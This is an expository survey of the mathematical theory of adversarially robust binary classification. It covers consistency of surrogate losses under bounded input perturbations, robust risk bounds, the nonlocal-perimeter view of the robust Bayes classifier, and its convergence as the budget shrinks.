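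In *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, Frank (2025) states that a loss is consistent for clean error exactly when $C^*_\phi(\eta) < \phi(0)$ for every $\eta$ other than 1/2. Adversarial consistency also requires this inequality at $\eta = 1/2$.

The losses that pass are harder to optimise. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat for all negative scores, so an example that the adversary pushes well over the boundary contributes no gradient. Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem applies only if training gets close to the minimum, and a non-convex loss may make that less likely.

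### The minimax theorem behind the proof

Robust error is hard to analyse because the best score at one point depends on the scores around it. Frank and Niles-Weed avoid this problem by fixing the attack before choosing the classifier. Pydi and Jog had already made this possible for robust error, using a game in which the adversary shifts the two classes. Frank and Niles-Weed's proof requires the same change of order for the surrogate risk.

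The shifted distributions available to the adversary form an "infinity-Wasserstein ball" of radius $\epsilon$. This is the set of all distributions that one can produce from the original by moving every piece of probability mass a distance of at most $\epsilon$. (Other Wasserstein distances limit an average of the distances moved, whereas this one limits the largest.) Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of label-0 and label-1 examples, scaled by their shares of the data. Let $P_0'$ and $P_1'$ be shifted versions from their respective balls, $P'$ their sum, and $\eta'$ the resulting probability of label 1 at each point. Then

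$$\inf_f R^\epsilon(f) = \max_{P_0',P_1'} \int \min(\eta', 1-\eta')\,dP', \qquad \inf_f R^\epsilon_\phi(f) = \max_{P_0',P_1'} \int C^*_\phi(\eta')\,dP'.$$

Both right-hand sides are clean problems on shifted data, and a learner could solve them point by point. Frank later proved that any attack that attains the maximum for the surrogate also attains it for the error count.

Take an attack $P_0^*, P_1^*$ that is optimal for the surrogate, with $P^*$ and $\eta^*$ defined accordingly. For any sequence $f_n$,

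$$R^\epsilon_\phi(f_n) \;\ge\; \int \phi(f_n)\,dP_1^* + \int \phi(-f_n)\,dP_0^* \;\ge\; \int C^*_\phi(\eta^*)\,dP^* \;=\; \inf_f R^\epsilon_\phi(f).$$

If the left-hand side tends to the minimum, both gaps must close. As the right-hand gap closes, $f_n$ comes close to minimising the ordinary surrogate risk on the attacked data, and as the left-hand gap closes, the fixed attack becomes as damaging to $f_n$ as any other attack within the budget. Frank and Niles-Weed show that robust error tends to its minimum if the same two properties hold with errors in place of losses, so it remains to derive the properties for errors from those for losses.

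For the attacked data this is easy, because any loss that meets their condition is also consistent for clean error. The hard part is comparing the fixed attack with the worst one. The fixed attack might move an example to a point with a score of $1/n$ on the correct side when another permitted point has a score of $1/n$ on the wrong side. The losses at the two points are almost the same, but only the second point is misclassified.

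The condition $C^*_\phi(1/2) < \phi(0)$ rules this out. It implies that, for some positive $c$ and $\delta$ and every $\eta$, any score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss at least $\delta$ above the minimum for that $\eta$. As a sequence approaches the minimum, the share of attacked data with scores in this range must therefore go to zero. Nearly all examples that the fixed attack leaves correctly classified then have scores beyond $c$ on the correct side. For these examples, the worst loss over permitted perturbations is nearly equal to the loss under the fixed attack, so it stays below $\phi(0)$ and no permitted perturbation causes an error. In the ball example, every score is within $1/n$ of zero, and a convex loss does not penalize such scores.

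Frank and Niles-Weed note that the argument extends beyond balls to any perturbation set for which similar existence and minimax theorems hold.

### How typical the counterexample is

A classification problem with two identical classes and a budget large enough to move any example anywhere in the data is hardly realistic. The theorem requires consistency for every distribution, so a loss can fail this requirement because of a few odd cases and still work well on the data that matter. Frank asked on which distributions convex losses fail.

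Her answer covers distributions with a density and losses that are consistent for clean error but satisfy $C^*_\phi(1/2) = \phi(0)$, which include the hinge and logistic losses. Such a loss is adversarially consistent for a given distribution if and only if the robust Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy, meaning that every set between the intersection and the union of any two optimal sets is also optimal. In the ball example, labelling everything 0 and labelling everything 1 are both optimal. The set on which $f_n$ predicts label 1 contains only the centre. It lies between the two optimal sets but has robust error 1, so the classifier is not unique up to degeneracy.

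Uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack leaves no probability mass at points where both labels are equally likely. Away from such ties, even a convex loss adds an extra penalty to scores that are near zero or on the wrong side, so the earlier argument applies. This half of the result doesn't require a density, and it covers every distribution whose lowest robust error is zero, such as two classes more than $2\epsilon$ apart.

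For the other half, Frank constructs a function $\hat\eta$, defined at every point of the space, that gives the probability of label 1 under an optimal attack. The sets $\{\hat\eta > 1/2\}$ and $\{\hat\eta \ge 1/2\}$ are both robust Bayes classifiers. If the optimum isn't unique, some set $\tilde A$ between them is not optimal. She takes a minimiser of the surrogate risk and, wherever $\hat\eta = 1/2$, changes its score to $1/n$ inside $\tilde A$ and $-1/n$ outside. As $n$ grows, the surrogate risk tends to its minimum, but the robust error stays equal to that of $\tilde A$.

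**Gaussian classes.** Take two Gaussian classes on the line with means $-m$ and $m$, equal variances and equal weights. For budgets $\epsilon$ below $m$, the threshold at the origin is the unique optimum, so convex losses are consistent. Once $\epsilon$ reaches $m$, both constant classifiers are optimal and consistency fails. The adversary can then make the two classes identical, so the lowest surrogate risk is $\phi(0)$. Any classifier with scores $\pm 1/n$ approaches this risk as $n$ grows, because the loss on each example is at most $\phi(-1/n)$.

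Frank's sequence for this case gives a positive score only to the point $x = 1$. With $m = s = 1$ and a budget of 1.5, its robust error is 65%, against an optimum of 50%. The threshold at the origin also approaches the lowest surrogate risk when its scores are tiny. Converging to that threshold would not necessarily be disastrous, since its clean error is far lower than that of the optimal constants.

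The failure disappears when the classes have unequal weights. If 70% of examples have label 0 and $\epsilon \ge m$, the adversary can still make the two distributions coincide, but label 1 then has probability 30% at every point, so there are no ties. When $\epsilon < m$, the attacked classes tie only at the threshold, which has probability zero. Convex losses are therefore consistent at every budget. They are also consistent at every budget for a narrow Gaussian class inside a wide one with the same mean, where Frank showed that the optimum is always unique under her assumptions. For the linear densities whose optimal boundary vanishes suddenly, convex losses fail only at a budget of about 0.225, where the threshold and the constant classifier are equally good.

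**A failure at every positive budget.** Another of Frank's examples has inputs spread uniformly over $[-1, 1]$. Label 1 has probability 1/4 to the left of zero and 3/4 to the right. The ordinary Bayes classifier is unique up to sets of probability zero, with a threshold at the origin and a clean error of 25%. For any positive budget up to 1/3, however, every threshold $y$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ is a robust Bayes classifier. Its robust error is

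$$\underbrace{\tfrac18 + \tfrac38(y+\epsilon)}_{\text{label-1 errors}} + \underbrace{\tfrac18 + \tfrac38(\epsilon - y)}_{\text{label-0 errors}} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34\epsilon,$$

which doesn't depend on $y$. Moving the threshold to the right exposes label-1 examples exactly as fast as it protects label-0 examples. At budgets of 1/3 and above, both constant classifiers are optimal, so uniqueness still fails.

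The robust error can be well above the optimum even at a small budget. One minimiser of the adversarial hinge risk has a score of 1 to the right of $\epsilon$, $-1$ to the left of $-\epsilon$, and zero in between. Suppose we change the zeros to $-1/n$, except at the single point $-\epsilon$, where the score becomes $1/n$. The surrogate risk still tends to its minimum as $n$ grows, but the adversary can cause an error on every label-0 example to the right of $-2\epsilon$ and every label-1 example to the left of $2\epsilon$. At a budget of 0.1, the robust error is 40%, compared with an optimum of 32.5%.

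This example also depends on a coincidence. If label 1 had a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.75 on the right, the only best threshold at small budgets would be $-\epsilon$. All the failures above need some exact balance between the classes, which real data are unlikely to have, so the reply to Meunier and colleagues is fairly convincing about consistency. But consistency describes only the limit. If a distribution is close to an exact tie, the surrogate risk may have to be extremely close to its minimum before the robust error improves.

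### How fast robust error follows the surrogate

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) points out that even with a consistent loss, the model with the lower surrogate risk may not have the lower error. A surrogate risk bound is more useful because it limits the excess robust error, $R^\epsilon(f) - R^\epsilon_*$, in terms of the excess surrogate risk, $R^\epsilon_\phi(f) - R^\epsilon_{\phi,*}$. Stars mark the lowest possible values.

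The easiest case is a distribution whose lowest robust error is zero. If the adversary can make $f$ misclassify an example, the worst-case loss on that example is at least $\phi(0)$, so

$$R^\epsilon(f) \le \frac{R^\epsilon_\phi(f)}{\phi(0)}.$$

When the lowest robust error is zero, the lowest surrogate risk is also zero, so both sides of the bound already measure the excess over the minimum. With the logistic loss, an adversarial risk of 0.05 guarantees a robust error of at most 7.2%. Frank's bound applies to both convex and non-convex losses, which is reassuring for data with well-separated classes.

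Frank and Niles-Weed proved, without any assumption about the data, that the excess robust error is at most the excess surrogate risk for the $\rho$-margin loss. At every $\eta$, the lowest expected $\rho$-margin loss equals the lowest error probability, $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. By the minimax theorem, the lowest surrogate risk therefore equals the lowest robust error. Because the loss is also at least as large as the error count, the surrogate risk is at least the robust error, and subtracting the common minimum from both gives the bound.

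Frank's 2025 paper extends linear bounds to other losses under a noise condition on the attacked data. Suppose that some optimal attack for the surrogate keeps the probability of label 1 at least $\kappa$ away from 1/2 almost everywhere, and that $C^*_\phi(1/2-\kappa) < \phi(0)$. Then

$$R^\epsilon(f) - R^\epsilon_* \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{R^\epsilon_\phi(f) - R^\epsilon_{\phi,*}}{\phi(0) - C^*_\phi(1/2-\kappa)}.$$

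The constant in front, about 2.62, comes from treating confident and weak scores separately. If an example keeps a confident correct score under the fixed attack but another perturbation causes an error, the worst-case loss must be well above the loss under the fixed attack. If the score is only weakly correct, its loss already exceeds that of the best score, because the noise condition rules out ties. Frank chooses the threshold between the two cases so that both give the same constant.

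An adversarially consistent loss satisfies the condition with $\kappa = 0$, so its bound holds for every distribution. The total constant is 5.2 for the $\rho$-margin loss and about 11.3 for the sigmoid shifted by 1. The direct proof for the $\rho$-margin loss gives 1, so the general constant is not always the best possible.

Convex losses need a positive $\kappa$. In one of Frank's examples, label 1 has probability 1/4 on the left and 3/4 on the right, and a gap of width $2\delta$ separates the two halves. For budgets up to $\delta$, leaving the data unchanged is an optimal attack, so $\kappa = 1/4$. The constant is then 5.2 for the hinge loss and about 20 for the logistic loss. Without the gap, the example resembles the distribution on which convex losses fail at every budget. The original data are just as far from a tie, but the adversary can create one by mixing the two halves near the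 boundary. A noise condition on the original data is therefore not enough. It is an open question which properties of the data guarantee the condition after an attack.

For Gaussian classes of unequal size, the bound weakens as their shares approach one half. With the hinge loss and $\epsilon \ge m$, the bound's constant is $1.31/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the distance of the rarer class's share from one half. The constant is 6.5 for classes of 70% and 30%, but about 1,300 for classes of 50.1% and 49.9%, where the bound guarantees nothing at an excess surrogate risk of 0.001.

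If the optimum is unique but $\eta^*$ takes values arbitrarily close to 1/2, no positive $\kappa$ exists. Gaussian classes with budgets below $m$ are of this kind. Frank proves a general bound for such cases that depends on two functions. The first, $\Psi$, comes from clean classification and equals $\Psi(\theta) = \theta$ for the hinge loss. The second, $H(z)$, is the smallest concave function that is at least the share of attacked data with $\eta^*$ within $z$ of 1/2. Up to constants, the excess robust error is at most

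$$\Lambda + \sqrt{H(\Lambda)\log\frac{1}{2H(\Lambda)}}, \qquad \Lambda = \Psi^{-1}(\text{excess surrogate risk}/6),$$

when the excess is small. This tends to zero, which proves convergence, but the square root makes it slower than the linear bounds. For equal Gaussian classes, the share of attacked data near a tie grows in proportion to $1/(m-\epsilon)$ as the budget approaches $m$, and the bound deteriorates accordingly.

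The bound is very loose with its actual constants. For $m = 0.5$, $s = 1$ and a budget of 0.25, the lowest robust error is 40%, but the excess hinge risk has to fall below about 0.0002 before the bound rules out a robust error of 100%. Frank attributes a factor of six to the method of proof and leaves open how close any of her bounds are to the best possible, so the loose bound is not evidence that training converges as slowly as the bound allows.

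Another way to use a convex loss is to change the cut-off after training. Frank notes that in 2023 Li and Telgarsky proved a surrogate bound for convex losses that allows a nonzero cut-off between the labels. In the ball example, raising the cut-off from 0 to $2/n$ makes $f_n$ predict label 0 everywhere, which is optimal. The same change fixes the hinge-loss sequence on the uniform data by turning it into a threshold at $\epsilon$.

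### When the model cannot represent every function

So far, $f$ could be any measurable function. For a linear model or a neural network of fixed size, the relevant target is the lowest robust error within its class. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) argues that consistency over all functions is irrelevant to learning with a restricted class. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* recounts a 2012 result that, even without an adversary, the model that minimises a convex surrogate can have an error close to 100% when another model in the same class has an error close to zero.

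Work on restricted classes often starts with a weaker property, calibration, which considers one input at a time. A loss is calibrated if, at each input, nearly minimizing the expected loss also nearly minimizes the probability of error. Calibration is equivalent to consistency over all functions when there is no adversary, but under attack it is necessary and not sufficient.

Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack. If the weight vector has length 1 and perturbations have $\ell_2$ size at most $\epsilon$, the adversary can change a score by up to $\epsilon$, so a prediction is robust only if its score is more than $\epsilon$ from zero. At an input where both labels are equally likely, a score of zero minimises any convex loss, but it counts as an error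 for both labels, while a score more than $\epsilon$ from zero is wrong only half the time. They also found that suitably shifted non-convex losses avoid this problem, and that convex losses can be calibrated if the data satisfy a low-noise condition.

*Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (Awasthi, Frank and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative result to generalised linear models and one-layer ReLU networks. The result covers losses of the form that adversarial training uses, which take the worst-case value of a convex $\phi$. The paper also showed that calibration does not guarantee consistency within these classes, refuting a claim by Bao and colleagues about linear models. In its experiments on simulated data, many calibrated losses were not consistent.

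The same paper concludes that, without assumptions about the distribution, no continuous surrogate is consistent under attack. The apparent conflict with Frank and Niles-Weed's theorem comes from different definitions. Awasthi and colleagues compare a model with the best one in its class and count a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Frank and Niles-Weed allow all measurable functions and assign a zero score to one of the labels. Meunier and colleagues criticise the first convention as unsuitable for studying consistency. Under it, a model that always scores zero is wrong every time on evenly split data, even without an adversary, so the hinge loss would not be consistent for clean error either.

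The positive results for restricted classes again involve the $\rho$-margin loss. Awasthi and colleagues prove that it is consistent for linear models and some ReLU-based classes, under further conditions, if some model in the class attains the lowest surrogate risk. They give a similar guarantee for one-layer networks when the loss takes the worst case over the perturbations. The assumption that some model attains the lowest risk excludes cases where a sequence of models approaches that value but no model in the class reaches it.

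Frank and Niles-Weed report that Mao, Mohri and Zhong went further in 2023 by giving a quantitative bound for a variant of the adversarial $\rho$-margin loss within typical model classes. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* proves that, for convex losses and for symmetric ones such as the sigmoid, no non-trivial bound of this type holds across all distributions for linear models or neural networks. Cross-entropy, the usual loss in adversarial training, reduces to the convex logistic loss when there are two classes, so any guarantee for it has to rely on properties of the data.

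## Small perturbation budgets: which Bayes classifier is selected, and how fast

As the perturbation budget shrinks to zero, robust error approaches clean error, so the robust Bayes classifier should approach an ordinary Bayes classifier. If several classifiers share the lowest clean error, how the budget penalises boundaries may determine which one it approaches. If there is only one, the question is how far its boundary is from the robust classifier's at a given budget. Both questions concern exact minimisers of robust error over all classifiers, so neither involves surrogate losses.

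### Robust error as clean error plus a perimeter

The nonlocal perimeter comes from separating the errors that an attack causes from those that are there without one. A label-0 example in $A^\epsilon$ either lies in $A$ already, which makes it a clean error, or lies outside $A$ but close enough for the adversary to push it in. Label-1 examples split in the same way. In terms of the scaled class densities $p_0$ and $p_1$,

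$$R^\epsilon(A) = R(A) + \int_{A^\epsilon \setminus A} p_0\,dx + \int_{(A^c)^\epsilon \setminus A^c} p_1\,dx.$$

The last two terms sum to $\epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A)$, the perimeter term of Bungert and colleagues. The identity holds exactly for every budget and any way of measuring distance.

The perimeter counts label-0 examples in a strip just outside $A$ and label-1 examples in a strip just inside it. It excludes examples that the classifier already gets wrong, because attacking them adds no error. A classifier that mislabels every example therefore has a perimeter of zero, so a small perimeter is useful only if the clean error is also small.

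Bungert and colleagues also prove that the perimeter is submodular:

$$\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A\cup B) + \mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A\cap B) \le \mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A) + \mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(B).$$

Clean error satisfies the same relation with equality. So if $A$ and $B$ are both robust Bayes classifiers, the robust errors of their union and intersection add up to at most twice the minimum, which means the union and intersection are also optimal.

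Submodularity also allows a convex reformulation. Instead of a set, one can look for a function $u$ with values between 0 and 1 that minimises the worst-case average of $|u-y|$, where the labels $y$ are 0 or 1. Thresholding a minimiser at a suitable level gives a robust Bayes classifier. Up to rescaling, $|u-y|$ is the hinge loss, so choosing this level is the same change of cut-off that restored consistency for convex losses.

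### How the norm prices boundary directions

Suppose a smooth piece of the decision boundary has Euclidean unit normal $n$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can move an example towards this boundary by at most $\epsilon\|n\|_*$, where $\|n\|_* = \max_{\|h\|\le 1} n\cdot h$ is the dual of the attack norm. For small $\epsilon$, each unit of boundary area therefore adds about $\epsilon(p_0+p_1)\|n\|_*$ to the adversarial risk.

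| Attack norm | Dual norm | Cost when $n$ points along an axis | Cost when $n$ has $d$ equal coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | 1 | $\sqrt d$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 1 | $1/\sqrt d$ |

An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change every coordinate at once, so a linear boundary that depends equally on all of them is much easier to cross than one at the same Euclidean distance that depends on a single coordinate. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the perturbation needed is about 55 times smaller. Under $\ell_1$ attacks, the boundary that depends on all the coordinates is harder to cross, because the adversary has to divide its budget among them.

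### Which Bayes classifier remains in the limit

If both labels are equally likely throughout some region, the ordinary Bayes boundary can run through it anywhere. To see what robust error does with this freedom, subtract the lowest clean error $R_*$ and divide by $\epsilon$:

$$\frac{R^\epsilon(A) - R_*}{\epsilon} = \frac{R(A)-R_*}{\epsilon} + \mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A).$$

As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the first term on the right grows without limit unless $A$ comes close to being a Bayes classifier. This term is zero for every Bayes classifier, so only the perimeter distinguishes them. This suggests that the robust optimum approaches a Bayes classifier of least perimeter.

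Bungert and Stinson (2024), in *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning*, turned this argument into a theorem for Euclidean attacks. Every sequence of robust Bayes classifiers with $\epsilon \to 0$ has a subsequence that converges to a Bayes classifier of least weighted perimeter. Convergence here means that the volume on which the two classifiers disagree tends to zero. If the densities are continuous, the weighted perimeter is

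$$\mathrm{Per}(A) = \int_{\partial A} (p_0+p_1)\,dS,$$

the area of the boundary (its length, in the plane) weighted by the density of the data.

The theorem requires the data to fill a bounded domain with a reasonably regular edge, with total density above some positive constant there. Both class densities must be bounded and have "bounded variation", which allows jumps but not endless oscillation. The theorem also requires a "source condition" on the limit, which is that some least-perimeter Bayes classifier has approximations whose nonlocal perimeters tend to its weighted perimeter and which differ from it only on a volume that shrinks faster than $\epsilon$. A smooth boundary and continuous densities are enough, since the classifier can then serve as its own approximation.

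The source condition can fail when densities jump, and it does in the one-dimensional example that Bungert and Stinson use to illustrate the theorem. The data lie between $-2$ and 2, with these densities:

| | $-2$ to $-1$ | $-1$ to 1 | 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 3/16 | 2/16 | 0 |
| $p_1$ | 0 | 2/16 | 5/16 |

Every threshold from $-1$ to 1 (with label 1 on its right) is a Bayes classifier with a clean error of 25%. A threshold strictly inside this range has weighted perimeter 4/16, the sum of the two class densities. Where the densities jump, the weighted perimeter can take the lower of the values on either side. Just to the left of $-1$ there are only label-0 examples, with density 3/16, so the threshold at $-1$ has weighted perimeter 3/16, the smallest of all these classifiers. The paper concludes that the imbalance between the classes favours label 1.

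Robust error doesn't in fact favour this threshold. To get the cheaper perimeter at budget $\epsilon$, the threshold has to move a full $\epsilon$ to the left of $-1$, where it mislabels a mass of $3\epsilon/16$ in order to save $\epsilon/16$ compared with a threshold in the middle. The robust errors are

- $(4+5\epsilon)/16$ for the threshold at $-1$,
- $(4+6\epsilon)/16$ for the threshold at $-1-\epsilon$,
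- $(4+4\epsilon)/16$ for every threshold from $-1+\epsilon$ to $1-\epsilon$.

For budgets up to 1/2, no classifier can have an error below the last value, because an adversary can force this error by moving label-0 examples right by $\epsilon$ and label-1 examples left by $\epsilon$. The robust optimum can therefore be almost anywhere in the middle, however small the budget. The selection theorem doesn't cover this example, but the example shows how the limiting perimeter treats jumps.

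With continuous densities the selection works as expected. Suppose $p_0 = p_1 = c(1+x^2)$ between $-1$ and 1, with label 0 more likely further left and label 1 more likely further right. A threshold at $\alpha$, at least $\epsilon$ from either end of the tied region, adds

$$c\int_{\alpha-\epsilon}^{\alpha+\epsilon}(1+x^2)\,dx = 2c\epsilon\left(1+\alpha^2+\tfrac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

to the clean error. This is smallest at $\alpha = 0$, where the data are sparsest. In higher dimensions, if the density is constant over the tied region, the boundary takes the shortest route across it.

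### Boundaries that move with their curvature

When the Bayes classifier is unique, one can ask how the robust boundary moves away from it as the budget grows. On the line, García Trillos and Murray's endpoint condition balances $p_1$ at a distance $\epsilon$ inside the boundary against $p_0$ at a distance $\epsilon$ outside. In higher dimensions the shape of the boundary also matters. For Euclidean attacks and a smooth boundary, Morris and colleagues quote their condition in the form

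$$p_1(x-\epsilon n)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1-\epsilon\kappa_i) = p_0(x+\epsilon n)\prod_{i=1}^{d-1}(1+\epsilon\kappa_i).$$

Here $n$ is the outward direction at the boundary point $x$, and the $\kappa_i$ are the curvatures of the boundary, positive where the region bulges outwards like a ball. The products measure areas. For example, a patch of a sphere gets larger when pushed outwards by $\epsilon$ and smaller when pushed inwards. So when a bulging region grows slightly, the area where label-0 examples become exposed is larger than the area where label-1 examples become protected. At equal densities, shrinking the region therefore reduces the robust error.

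Expanding the condition for small $\epsilon$ gives the speed at which the boundary leaves its Bayes position. With $p = p_0+p_1$, $H = \sum_i \kappa_i$ and $s$ for the outward displacement,

$$\frac{ds}{d\epsilon} = -\frac{pH + \partial_n p}{|\nabla(p_1-p_0)|} \quad\text{at } \epsilon = 0.$$

The term $\partial_n p$ is the rate at which the total density rises in the outward direction, and it produces the drift towards sparser data already seen in one dimension. The term $pH$ is new. It connects robust classification with mean curvature flow, in which every point of a surface moves inwards at a speed equal to its curvature, so bumps flatten and circles shrink until they vanish. If the region with label 1 is a disc of radius $\rho$ and $p$ is constant, its edge retreats by about $\epsilon p/(\rho\,|\nabla(p_1-p_0)|)$, so small discs shrink fastest. The boundary moves more slowly where $p_1-p_0$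 changes sharply across it.

This description is only formal, because it assumes that the robust boundary stays smooth. Bungert and Stinson suggest another way to obtain the same flow, by repeating the minimisation at budget $\epsilon$ and treating each repetition as a time step. They expect these steps to approach a weighted mean curvature flow as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but leave this to future work.

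### How far apart the two classifiers can be

The speed formula suggests that a smooth boundary moves by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. At a sharp corner the curvature is infinite, so the formula does not apply, and the boundary might move further. Morris and colleagues prove bounds for both cases.

The Hausdorff distance measures the gap. It is the largest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point of the other. Only points in a fixed bounded set count, so what happens infinitely far away has no effect. This distance is stricter than the volume of disagreement in the selection theorem. If a robust classifier gave label 1 to a tiny speck deep inside the label-0 region, the volume would hardly change, but the Hausdorff distance would be large.

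The main assumption behind these results rules out ties between $p_0$ and $p_1$ except on the Bayes boundary. The densities must be continuous and their sum must be positive. Near the boundary, the densities must also be Lipschitz, and $|p_1-p_0|$ must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. If the boundary is smooth, it is enough that the densities are continuously differentiable and that $\nabla(p_1-p_0)$ is never zero on the boundary. The Bayes classifier is then unique, so these results cover the opposite case from the selection theorem.

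For budgets up to 1, the Hausdorff distance between the robust and the ordinary Bayes classifier is at most

- $C\sqrt\epsilon$ if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not infinitely sharp cusps,
- $C\epsilon$ if the boundary is smooth enough for its curvature to stay bounded.

Both bounds hold for attacks in any norm, but the definition of smoothness depends on the norm. For example, an axis-aligned cube counts as smooth under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

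The same paper reports an earlier bound by Morris and Murray of order $\epsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which is weak in high dimensions. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 10$, and ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 0.68 and the new ones are 0.1 and 0.01. Halving the earlier bound in ten dimensions requires dividing the budget by 4,096. The new exponents don't depend on the dimension, although the constant in the smooth case grows in proportion to $d$ when the other properties of the densities stay fixed.

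### Comparing with a classifier that has a ball removed

A direct proof from the curvature condition would require the robust optimum to have a smooth boundary, which nobody has proved in general. Morris and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing the optimum with a slightly altered classifier.

Suppose a robust optimum $A$ gives label 1 to a point $x_*$ at a distance $D$ outside the Bayes region, and to everything within $\epsilon$ of $x_*$. Take the ball $B$ of radius $r$ around $x_*$, and relabel everything within $\epsilon$ of $B$ as 0. Label-0 examples in $B$ are now safe from attack, so those that the adversary could previously exploit become a gain. In return, some label-1 examples within $2\epsilon$ of $B$ lose their protection. If we stretch the set of gained points away from $x_*$ by the factor $\lambda = 1+2\epsilon/r$, it covers all of these losses. The robust error therefore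 falls by at least

$$\int_{A^\epsilon\cap B}\Big[p_0(x) - \lambda^d\,p_1\big(x_*+\lambda(x-x_*)\big)\Big]dx.$$

If this integral is positive, $A$ was not optimal after all.

Whether it is positive depends on the size of the ball. With $r = D/2$, the ball stays on the label-0 side of the Bayes boundary, and $p_0$ exceeds $p_1$ throughout it by a gap of order $D$. The stretching factor $\lambda^d$ is about $1+2d\epsilon/r$, so the stretching offsets this gap by an amount of order $d\epsilon/D$. The gap is larger than the offset once $D$ exceeds some multiple of $\sqrt{d\epsilon}$, so no optimum can extend that far.

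If the Bayes boundary is smooth, a ball whose radius doesn't shrink with $D$ fits outside it, but such a ball may not fit next to a sharp corner. In the smooth case, the proof places the ball's centre further out, so that its near side only just reaches the stray part of $A$. The penalty for stretching is now of order $d\epsilon$ and the advantage is still at least of order $D$, so the bound on $D$ improves to a multiple of $d\epsilon$.

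This argument shows that the robust classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier only near the Bayes boundary, however irregular that boundary is. The Lipschitz condition is needed only to bound the other half of the Hausdorff distance. If the Bayes region for label 1 had a very thin spike, the robust classifier might drop it completely, leaving the tip of the spike far from every point that the robust classifier labels 1.

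### Why these rates are probably the best possible

A corner shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the Bayes region is a quarter of the plane, and we round off its tip with an arc of radius $r$. This shortens the boundary by $(2-\pi/2)r$, which reduces the boundary's contribution to adversarial error by order $\epsilon r$. The area cut off is of order $r^2$, and the difference between the densities there is of order $r$, so clean error rises by order $r^3$. The reduction and the increase balance when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$.

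In Morris and colleagues' example, the difference between the densities grows with slope 1 and the perimeter has weight 1. Completing the calculation gives a best radius of about $2.7\sqrt\epsilon$, and the tip retreats by about $1.1\sqrt\epsilon$. At a budget of 0.01, the tip moves by 0.11, eleven times the budget. For a disc of radius 1 under the same assumptions, the best radius is about $1-\epsilon$, which matches the linear rate.

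The two examples are not full proofs, because both approximate the nonlocal perimeter by the ordinary one and look for the best classifier within a single family of shapes. But the curvature formula independently gives the same linear rate, and a robust optimum seems unlikely to leave a corner sharp when rounding it lowers the robust risk on balance.

### What finite data add

The same rates hold with high probability for classifiers fitted to a large enough sample. Here the classifier labels only the sample points, and the adversary can move an example only onto another sample point. Both class densities must be bounded away from zero on a bounded domain, so either label can occur anywhere in the domain. When the sample is dense, every small ball contains examples of both classes, which stops the classifier from memorising the labels.

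The requirement on the sample size $n$ comes from the distance that probability mass has to travel to turn the population into the sample. In more than two dimensions, this distance is of order $\delta_n = (\log n/n)^{1/d}$. The square-root rate requires $\delta_n$ to be below a small multiple of $\epsilon^{3/2}$, and the linear rate requires it to be below a small multiple of $\epsilon^{2+\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is positive but can be arbitrarily small. For ten dimensions and a budget of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is roughly $10^{15}$ examples for the first rate and at least the $10^{20}$ mentioned earlier for the second. Morris and colleagues would expect about $\epsilon^{-d}$ examples, or $10^{10}$, to be enough for the linear rate, since the sample then has a point in every ball of radius $\epsilon$. They attribute the difference to technicalities in the proof. Even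 $\epsilon^{-d}$ grows exponentially with the dimension, so these guarantees don't apply to image datasets.

### Two-layer networks

All the results so far allow any classifier whatever, and a restricted class can behave differently, as Nakkiran's example with linear classifiers showed. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extend the selection principle to networks with one hidden layer,

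$$f_\theta(x) = b_0+\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x+b_i),$$

fitted to $n$ random examples. Their objective is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \ell\big(f_\theta(X_j),Y_j\big) + \epsilon_n\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_{\epsilon_n}(f_\theta) + \frac{\lambda_n}{2}\sum_{i=1}^m\big(a_i^2+\|w_i\|_2^2\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, and the last is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The product in the middle is the average amount by which an adversary can push the score in the wrong direction, which is up for label-0 examples and down for label-1 examples.

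For the loss $|f-y|$ and scores between 0 and 1, the first two terms sum to exactly the adversarial training loss. For cross-entropy they do not, because the penalty applies to the change in the score instead of the change in the loss. Lunk and colleagues call the two objectives loosely equivalent and find that they give similar results in experiments.

The theorem lets the sample and the network grow while the budget and the weight decay shrink, at linked rates:

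$$\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{\epsilon_n\sqrt n}\to 0,\qquad \frac{1}{\epsilon_n\sqrt{m_n}}\to 0,\qquad \frac{\lambda_n}{\epsilon_n}\to\alpha \text{ with } 0<\alpha<\infty.$$

So the budget has to shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt{m_n}$. One choice that works is $m_n = n$ with $\epsilon_n = \lambda_n = n^{-1/3}$. If the class densities are continuous and their sum is positive, minimisers of the objective then have a subsequence that converges to a function minimising

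$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_*\,(p_0+p_1)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

among all functions with the lowest expected loss. The "Barron seminorm" $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the smallest weight-decay cost at which an infinitely wide network can represent $f$. The first term is the counterpart of the weighted perimeter for functions with continuous values, and it contains the same dual norm.

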